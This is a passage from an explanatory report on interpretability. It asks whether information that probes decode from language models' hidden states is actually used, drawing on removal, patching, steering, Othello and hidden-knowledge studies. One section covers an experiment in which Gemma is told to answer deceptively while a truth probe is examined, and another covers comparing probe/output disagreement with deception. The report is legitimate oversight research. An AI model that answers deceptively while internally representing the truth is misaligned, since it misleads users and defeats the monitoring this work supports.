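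Using LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased the 45 parts of speech by removing only 45 directions. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. When they restored the part-of-speech labels, accuracy rose to 96.8%. BERT therefore uses parts of speech, but removing them lowered accuracy by 23 points rather than the 82 in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the phrase-boundary data, so they did not retest the best example of unused information.

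Removal can also delete too little. Many researchers delete only the direction of a single probe, and if the model's behavior doesn't change, they conclude that it did not need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained new probes after such deletions and found that they were usually as accurate as the old ones. Suppose a hidden state encodes the danger as two identical numbers, and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that number disables the probe but does not affect a model that reads the second.

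Jiang tested small four-layer networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. On two such tasks, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while removing as many random directions eliminated at most 4%. Most of the information that had seemed unused was therefore necessary. One training run of the remaining combination appears to be a real exception. Removing 23 directions brought new probes down to chance, but the network still solved the task. This is much clearer evidence of unused information than a single deletion could give, though it comes from one layer of one small network.

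Researchers disagree about how to check that a removal is complete. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends a probe trained only on the original hidden states, because the model is also frozen and cannot relearn the property. After a complete removal, this probe should assign equal probability to every value of the property. But in the example with two copies, such a probe might read the deleted copy and miss the one the model relies on. A probe retrained after the removal would find the remaining copy. It may also pick up traces that the model's fixed layers cannot read, but that error is safer when the claim is that the information is unused.

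Removing everything a linear probe could find can still leave the information usable. In the earlier example where a layer recovers the danger by multiplying two numbers, the dangerous and safe hidden states both average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may recover a property after LEACE, and tests for this with small neural networks.

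Later layers can also rebuild a property after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which removes the property from every layer in turn. Barez and colleagues note that a model may produce the same behaviour through another mechanism, so unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the model never used the information.

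In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 to the true depth, but removing this information had no effect. Blocking the network's attention to the one bracket that needed closing lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points. Further interventions suggested that the directions the probes had found help determine where the attention goes, so the lack of effect from removing depth information may not mean that the network ignored depth.

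### Why networks keep information they do not use

A transformer loses almost no information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states at the last token, both before and after training. Two prompts can share a hidden state only if the model has exceptional weights, which random initialization has zero probability of producing and ordinary training does not create. The paper also compared hidden states billions of times in six language models and found no two prompts with the same one. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, the hidden state therefore contains as much information about the danger as the prescription does, whether or not the model uses it.

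A linear probe can often read information that the model doesn't use, partly because layers add to a hidden state instead of replacing it. Information that one layer has made readable stays there until another layer cancels it. Training rewards better predictions, and removing harmless leftover information usually doesn't improve them. Attention also lets later tokens draw on a hidden state, so information that plays no part in the verdict on a prescription might be there to help predict a later sentence about side effects.

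Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens when training stops rewarding the use of something a model has already learned. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from an artificial process with two hidden variables, both of which mattered for prediction. Then they trained the networks further on decisions that depended on only one of the variables. To test without a probe whether the networks still used the other variable, they swapped input sequences that differed only in that variable's symbols and checked whether the decision changed.

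After further training on example answers, the irrelevant variable's effect on decisions fell to 15% of its original level. Probes still did 98% as well as before at reading the part of the variable that affects the next symbol, and the same networks still used the variable to predict ordinary symbols. This comes close to what people mean when they say that a model knew something but did not act on it.

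Information almost disappeared only when Li and colleagues trained some networks for ten times as long, with a strong penalty that kept shrinking their weights. Even then, this happened only to information that neither the decisions nor the next symbol depended on. The method of further training also mattered, since the irrelevant variable kept its influence on decisions under reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the original model.

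Experiments on real language models confirm that this kind of information survives further training, but not that the model stops using it. In three pairs of Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, the developer's own further training left the information about as readable as before. But when the researchers trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning without the penalty, the preferences that depended on the irrelevant variable became ten to twenty times stronger. In the small transformers, the same kind of training had usually made those preferences disappear.

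### Larger language models

BERT and the encoders used by Ravichander and colleagues are far smaller than current language models, and none of them were built to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Evidence from larger models mostly supports the same conclusion but is less clear.

Some of the evidence that probes find unused information relies on the same inference this report is examining, from what a probe can decode to what the model knew but failed to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model had to pick the correct value out of about fifty and chose wrongly. A probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, and the paper takes this as evidence that the value was "present but not used". The probe's accuracy supports the claim that the value was present, but supporting the claim that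 it was not used would require removing the information and finding that nothing changed. The information may have raised the correct value's score without making it the highest.

The same holds for the hospital. If the engineer removes the information about the danger from the hidden states and the model then approves many more dangerous prescriptions, the model normally does use that information, and something else outweighed it in this one case. If removal changes nothing the model does, the model probably doesn't use the information, and it becomes harder to say that the model knew. The claim that the model knew of the danger but ignored it fits best if removal changes some other behaviour, such as the model's answer to a direct question about the two drugs, but not its approvals.

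Two other studies compared what probes can read with what changes a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its broader category were decodable in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a pretrained model sequences from an artificial process. Statistics about which symbol tends to follow which were easy to decode, both when they were enough for good predictions and when the model had to combine evidence over a longer stretch. When it had to combine evidence, interventions suggested that the model used a richer representation instead of these statistics. This is a good example of decodable information that a model doesn't use, but the finding depends on which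 alternative representations the researchers thought to test.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed removal experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and examined a probe for truth. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a set of 16,384. Then they ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change to each would shift the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

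Next they removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 of the features on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did. A probe can therefore put much of its weight on features that have little effect on the model's answer.

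The difference shrank when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Random features flipped only 1%, so the probe-only features had some effect too. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, regardless of the facts, so the flips did not make the model more honest. Tiwari and colleagues had also started from a probe direction that, as a whole, was already known to affect the model's answers, so Gemma was using at least part of the information about truth that the probe could read.

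## Do interventions on hidden states show what a model uses?

Removing information from hidden states can show that a model needs it, but a drop in performance has many possible causes. Replacing the information is a more specific test, because researchers can check whether the model then behaves as if the new information were true. Suppose the engineer edits the model's hidden states for a safe prescription so that they represent it as dangerous. If the model then rejects the prescription and warns of bleeding, general damage to the hidden states is unlikely to explain the change.

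### Copying a hidden state from another run

Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one input with the hidden state from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save a hidden state. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace its hidden state with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the saved hidden state contains something that helps determine the answer.

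A hidden state contains many kinds of information, so this doesn't show which kind mattered. To find out, researchers can patch along a single direction, such as the one a probe reads. If v is a direction of length one, h_A the saved hidden state and h_B the one to edit, the result is

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The edited hidden state has A's value along v and B's values in every direction perpendicular to v. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, (3, 1) was dangerous, (1, 2) was safe, and the probe's weights were 1 and −1. Copying the whole hidden state turns (1, 2) into (3, 1). Patching along the probe's direction turns it into (2.5, 0.5), which gets the same danger score from the probe as (3, 1).

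This test is harder to apply to the hospital's model, because it approved the dangerous prescription and would presumably approve a safe one too. Patching between the two may never change the answer, even if the danger has some influence on it. Researchers therefore often measure the logit margin, which is the difference between the scores of two candidate answers before the model picks one. If "approve" scores 2 higher than "reject" for the dangerous prescription, and patching in a hidden state from a safe prescription raises that margin to 4, then something in the original hidden state was counting against approval, though not enough to prevent it.

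Another version of patching starts by damaging the input. In *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ran each question normally, then with the subject's tokens blanked out, and then with the tokens still blanked out but one hidden state restored from the normal run. If blanking lowers the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 10% and restoring a hidden state raises it to 50%, restoring that state has recovered half of the loss.

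### Adding a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction of length one and α is the strength of the push. A common choice for d is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, scaled to length one. In the example, the dangerous and safe averages differ by (2, −1), which has a length of about 2.24. Steering the safe prescription (1, 2) with α = 2.24 moves it to (3, 1).

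Steering makes the same change to the hidden states for every prescription, whatever drugs are on it, whereas patching copies values from a particular case. Strong steering can also produce hidden states unlike any the model normally computes.

Almost any large enough change will disturb a model's output, so both methods need controls. Researchers compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length, and count changes to the intended answer separately from changes to other answers. They also need to check cases where the answer should stay the same. If the engineer steers towards danger and the model starts rejecting prescriptions for moisturiser, or can no longer read the dose, the edit has changed more than the model's assessment of the interaction. As with probes, the engineer should choose the layer and strength on one set of cases and test them on another.

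### Editing the board in Othello

The best-known success comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The games were given as lists of squares, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

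A probe in the form of a small neural network could read the contents of each square from the hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the error rate was never below 25%. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this board, the researchers froze the probe and adjusted the hidden state until the probe reported a board with one square changed. Each step of the adjustment was

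h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

where L is the probe's penalty when the desired board counts as correct. They edited the hidden state of the latest move after the fourth layer, let the next layer run, edited its output too, and continued in this way to the last layer.

Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed ten moves, the researchers took the network's ten highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were scored against the edited board. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network cannot have seen those boards in training, so this result is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal board.

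Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, achieved the same control by adding a direction to the hidden states. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had reached only about 75% accuracy, which suggested that the board was stored in a complicated form. But Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so the relevant distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, so a probe for colour must combine ownership with the turn, which a linear probe cannot do.

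When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by pushing the hidden states in the "mine" direction, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by pushing towards "empty", it made 0.02 errors on average, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

In the same game, probes can sometimes read the board in layers where editing it does not change the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited an eight-layer network one layer at a time. Edits to the middle layers changed the predicted moves, mostly early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The network had probably used the board by then, as with phrase endings in BERT's last layer.

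In a one-layer network, the board could also be read, but editing it did not affect the moves. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that this network does not use the board to choose moves. They may be right, but the edits were made to the layer's output, so they could not affect anything the network computed within that layer.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy and finding similar features in all seven models. This is stronger evidence that the board can be decoded from many kinds of model. They call it considerably stronger evidence that models learn an internal board, but the case that a model uses the board still depends on the experiments that edited hidden states.

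Othello is an unusually favourable setting for interventions. The researchers knew the correct board after every move and could calculate exactly how each edit should change the legal moves. The network also had only one task, for which the board is plainly useful. None of this is true of a general-purpose model reading a prescription.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues also used a game with known rules, but they studied a general-purpose model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model guided an agent through a 9-by-9 grid, drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also forced the model to choose before reasoning.

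Probes were trained on the last three tokens before and after the reasoning to estimate what the model believed about its situation, then tested on situations that were not in the training data.

| Probe's accuracy | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the key? | 100% | 89.5% |
| Is the door open? | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact location, out of 39 squares | 34.8% | 13.1% |
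| Location to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

All this information was in the prompt, which stated outright whether the agent had the key. The high scores before reasoning are therefore unsurprising.

The researchers also needed to know what the model was trying to achieve, so they inferred a value for each situation from the model's own choices. If g(s) is the value of situation s, and s_a is the situation that action a leads to, they assumed that

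p(a) = e^g(s_a) / (sum of e^g(s_a′) over all four actions a′)

They then fitted g, a weighted sum of numbers from the hidden states, to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible. This worked only moderately well. On new situations, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions.

The belief-action gap combines the two estimates. It is the expected value of the best action, given the probes' beliefs, minus the expected value of the action the model took:

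R = max_a′ E[g(s_a′)] − E[g(s_a)]

E averages over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities the probes give them. For example, the probes might give an 80% chance that the agent is left of the key and a 20% chance that it is below the key.

| Action | Value if left of the key | Value if below the key | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Up | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |

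If the model moves up, the gap is 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2. Someone who knew the agent's location could always get 5, so uncertainty loses the model another 1.0 even if it makes the best choice. Okcu and colleagues calculate this loss separately because it does not reflect a failure to act on a belief.

Averaged over all decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the cost of uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So the model's actions became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 on situations that were not in the probes' training data.

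Some of this fall may be a side effect of the calculation. When a belief is spread over many squares, the expected values of the four moves become more alike, so a poor choice appears closer in value to the best one. The researchers also fitted the values to the model's own choices, separately before and after reasoning, and a better fit makes those choices look more sensible. The fall is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helped the model act on what it knew.

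Direct questions gave more intuitive evidence of a gap. Okcu and colleagues examined three wall collisions, and in each case the model correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points to check which move the model preferred and whether it could still describe its surroundings. The preference changed from a best move to a worse one in 161 instances, and in 66 of these the model answered every question about its surroundings correctly both before and after the change. As in the NetHack example, however, the questions may have prompted the model to work out the answers, and the researchers acknowledge this.

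### Changing the reasoning and changing the hidden states

The researchers then tried to change the model's choice. In one experiment, they paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally chosen with that grid 13% to 17%.

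In another, they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make. The table compares this with edits to the hidden states of at most the last 12 reasoning tokens.

| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
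|---|---|
| Added sentence, eventual move below 70% probability | 100% |
| Added sentence, 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| Added sentence, 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| Added sentence, 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Replacing all the hidden states in the window | 20.8% |
| Steering towards the move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few directions in the window | 0% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time, so the content of the added sentence mattered. But the sentence that named a move gave the model the answer just before it had to choose. Its effect shows that the model's choice depends on its written reasoning, but reveals little about whether the model uses its beliefs about walls and doors.

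The comparison between text and hidden states is also uneven. Transplanted reasoning changes all the hidden states the model computes from that text. The hidden-state intervention covered a window of at most 12 tokens, at one layer at a time, while the typical reasoning was about 1,480 tokens long. The model could still attend to everything before the window, including the arguments for the original move.

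The steering result has another weakness. The researchers chose the window because a probe could read from it how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the length of the reasoning alone, but they then tried to change which move the model chose. Hidden states there might show that the model has decided without storing the choice itself. The researchers also had no direction known to steer this model, so the experiment could not distinguish a bad target from a bad method.

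Most importantly for the question of knowledge, Okcu and colleagues never edited the decoded beliefs. The equivalent of the Othello experiment would have been to change "the way is blocked" to "the way is clear" in the hidden states and watch where the agent went. They found that a few edits gave little control over the model's moves, but they say that the information in the window may still affect those moves.

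### Shapes in engineering drawings

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a larger gap on a task from computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to draw parts. They gave eight language models a text list of the lines, circles and other shapes in a sketch, with their coordinates. The models had to choose the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as parallel, perpendicular or no relation.

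The answers were scored by macro-F1, which gives each relation equal weight and counts both missed cases and false alarms. Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Guessing would score 0.125. Mistral 7B, whose answers scored lowest, gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Adjusting for each model's preference for certain answers reduced the gap between the probes and the answers, but it was still at least 0.345.

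Probes on untrained copies of the models scored only 0.475 to 0.546, so the probe scores on the trained models depended at least partly on what those models had learned. But gradient-boosted trees, a conventional classifier, scored about 0.70 when trained on the raw coordinates. A probe could therefore score high even if the model had not already computed the relation.

The researchers then patched three of the models. They added noise to one of the two shapes, kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction, and restored the shape's original hidden states at one layer. Restoring them at the fourth layer recovered the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the probe depends on the shape's hidden states, as expected. It does not show whether the model's answers do, because the researchers did not check what the model itself would answer. Adding noise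 to one shape also changed the probe's prediction for an unrelated pair in about 35% of the cases.

Teplica and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how their interventions affected both the model's answers and a probe that predicted whether the model would answer a factual question correctly. Across eight models, largely the same interventions affected both, which suggests that signs of uncertainty arise in the same parts of a model as the answer. But this result doesn't show that the model uses its uncertainty, since one computation can influence two outputs without either influencing the other.

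For steering, Liang and colleagues did measure the models' own answers. They pushed the hidden states from "no relation" towards "parallel" and compared the effect with that of pushing in ten random directions. At the greatest strength, steering switched the answer to "parallel" in 0% to 7% of cases, about as often as random directions did. But in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the fourth layer changed 87.5% of answers to some other answer, while random directions changed 32.1%. Counting every change as a success would have made steering look very effective.

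Finally, the researchers trained the same three models on 400 labelled examples. Their scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above probes trained on the same examples. The trees scored at most 0.484 with 400 examples, so the models' hidden states made the task easier to learn. The training may have connected existing information to the answers or taught the models something new about geometry. Either way, much of the original gap arose because only the probe had seen labelled examples, as in *FactoryBench*.

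The title therefore overstates the evidence. The researchers tried only one kind of steering and two changes of category, and the information became useful to the models after a little training.

### Why a failed edit does not prove that information is unused

An edit, like a removal, can fail if the model has other copies of the information. Li and colleagues expected this problem in Othello-GPT, where later layers can use the hidden states of earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. They therefore edited successive layers.

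Later layers may also undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc, and the next layer flipped it back. The change persisted once they repeated the edit at further layers. If they had stopped after one edit, they might have concluded that the network did not use its board representation. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that the network may repair its own computations.

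A model can have more than one method for the same task. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, but in another model, a second method might have hidden the effect completely.

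An intervention can also fail because the direction is wrong. Steering Othello-GPT with the poor linear probes for black and white would probably have failed, although the model represented the board in a slightly different form. Drug interactions might well pose a similar problem, because a single average direction for "dangerous" would mix bleeding, heart rhythm problems and breathing difficulties, and the model may have no common representation of all three.

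Finally, researchers can miss an effect by counting only changed answers. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, one patch reduced the logit margin by 46.7% on average but changed only 4.2% of answers. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer, so a part may matter even if changing it alone leaves the answer the same. Teplica and colleagues say that larger models in particular are often insensitive to small interventions. The researchers therefore also switched off random groups of components many times and used regression to estimate how much each component contributed.

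### Why a successful edit does not prove that information is used

An edit can also work by creating a new influence. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

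We take the input 1 and patch in the values from the input 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally.

| | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patched network returns 3, as it would if the researchers had found where it stores its input. But the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. The patch took half the difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and added it to the second, which is otherwise inactive.

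Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified which parts of the model track the order of the names. Makelov's team searched for directions that, when patched, would make the model prefer "John". They searched once in a feed-forward part that seemed to play no role in this tracking and once in the full hidden state after the same layer.

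| Fall in the margin between the right and wrong name | Feed-forward part | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Patching along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the portion that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patching everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the full hidden state, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward part, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching everything slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. If the model used a feature there, copying it along with everything else should still have an effect.

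The usual precautions did not expose the problem. The direction worked on new sentences with different names and objects, and the researchers could find an even more effective direction after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers.

Other researchers have disputed the word "illusion", which Makelov and colleagues use for such results. In the tiny network, for example, the first two numbers can also be described by their sum and difference. The sum then carries the whole input to the output, the contributions of the difference and the third number cancel out, and the patched direction looks like the real route. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the tiny network, but argue that in real models such a description would have to mix numbers from separate components. They also find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward part along the way would contain two routes that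 cancel perfectly. This is a reasonable argument about which explanation is more likely, but the patches alone cannot establish which is correct.

The same problem affects methods that edit facts by changing a model's weights, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that many of these edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the effect almost vanishes without the part of that direction that has no influence on the layer's output. Researchers can therefore write a fact into a place the model did not previously read it from.

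A simpler mistake is to steer the answer itself. If the engineer finds a direction by comparing prescriptions the model rejected with ones it approved, pushing the hidden state along that direction in a late layer may only raise the score of the word "reject". The model would then reject more prescriptions, including harmless ones, and the experiment would not show whether it uses information about drug interactions.

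### Testing one edit on two behaviours

To show convincingly that a model uses some information, researchers need to test both removing it and adding it. Removing the danger signal from the hidden state for a dangerous prescription should make the model more likely to approve it, and adding that signal for a safe one should make approval less likely. Both effects should be larger than those of random edits of the same size and should leave unrelated answers unchanged. They should also persist when the engineer replaces the whole hidden state instead of editing one direction. Ideally, the edit has specific consequences, as in Othello, where editing one disc changed particular legal moves. For example, adding a bleeding risk should make the model warn about bleeding but not drowsiness.

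To test whether the model has the information but fails to act on it, the engineer can again compare approvals with answers to a direct question. The engineer starts two prompts with the same prescription, then adds the request for approval to one and the question of whether the drugs are safe together to the other. Each token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prescription's hidden states are identical in both prompts, and the engineer can make the same edit to both.

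| Does the edit change the answer to the question? | Does it change the approval margin? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information for both, and in the original case other influences outweighed it |
| Yes | No | The model uses the information when asked but not when approving |
| No | Yes | The edit affects approval in some other way, for example by favouring the word "reject" |
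| No | No | The edit failed, or the model does not use this information for either |

The second row fits the claim that the model knew but did not act, unless approval relies on another copy of the information that the edit did not change. To check for such a copy, the engineer should repeat the test at other layers and with the whole hidden state.

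## Is the hidden knowledge already in the model's answer probabilities?

Before editing hidden states, the engineer could do a simpler check of the model's output scores. The hospital's model approves a prescription whenever "approve" scores higher than "reject", so its answer shows only which word scored higher. Even if the model approves every prescription, the logit margin between the two words may be smaller for dangerous prescriptions than for safe ones. If so, the output scores contain information about the danger, and the engineer can read it without a probe.

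### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The most careful case for hidden knowledge avoids comparing a probe's score with a single word. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected right and wrong answers to each question and scored every answer with several methods. They define a model's knowledge of the question, according to one method, as

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

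K is equivalent to an AUROC within a single question. External methods may use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while internal methods may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gets a clearly higher average K than every external one.

The researchers compared a linear probe with three external methods: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and took the probability of the word "True". One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

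| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model labelled each answer right or wrong. The people and products in the probe's training questions did not appear in the test, so the probe could not have memorised the facts.

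The probe had the highest K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average lead over the best external method was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, and 40% overall. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts the model knows perfectly but practically never states. However, the probe reads hidden states computed after the model has been given the right answer, so this is closer to recognising a name on a list than to recalling it. Luck also plays some part, because with four wrong answers, as in the Volvo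 example, a random ordering would put the added answer first one time in five. Luck would matter much less for questions with dozens of wrong answers.

As in *FactoryBench*, only the probe had learned from labelled examples. P(True) was the best of the three external scores in every comparison, but it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980. A small classifier trained on all three scores might have told such answers apart. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires beating every external method, and the researchers tested only three.

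Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the probabilities of the model's words. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 0.83 against 0.79. On tasks that required different skills from the training task, the probes were no better than the probabilities. Orgad and colleagues also concluded that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. But a probe can detect a doubtful answer without any information about the right one, which is why Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question.

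### When the probe and the answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined individual disagreements between probes and answers. They gave two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, questions with two possible answers from three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false statements. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

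| | Model's output | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Some researchers had compared disagreements between a probe and a model's output to deception. If that comparison fits, the probe should assign high probability to the right answer while the output assigns high probability to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found few such cases on BoolQ and SciQ. Usually either the probe or the output had low confidence.

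On BoolQ and CREAK, the probes were also much better calibrated than the model's outputs. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A probe that assigns the right answer a probability of 55% when the model assigns it 10% will count as correct, but 55% hardly indicates a firm belief.

The gain from averaging on SciQ suggests that the output contained information the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues call this heterogeneity, meaning that probes and outputs do better on different questions.

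CREAK was the exception, with many confident contradictions. But the model's answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing, and the researchers thought a better prompt might change the result. The probes again had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

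### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can be so miscalibrated that it looks completely ignorant. Suppose the hospital's model has to answer YES or NO when asked whether the drugs on a prescription are safe together. The margin here is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, so the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero.

| Prescription | Correct answer | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 3.5 |
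|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | YES | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| B | YES | 3.8 | YES | YES |
| C | YES | 3.1 | YES | NO |
| D | NO | 3.4 | YES | NO |
| E | NO | 2.5 | YES | NO |

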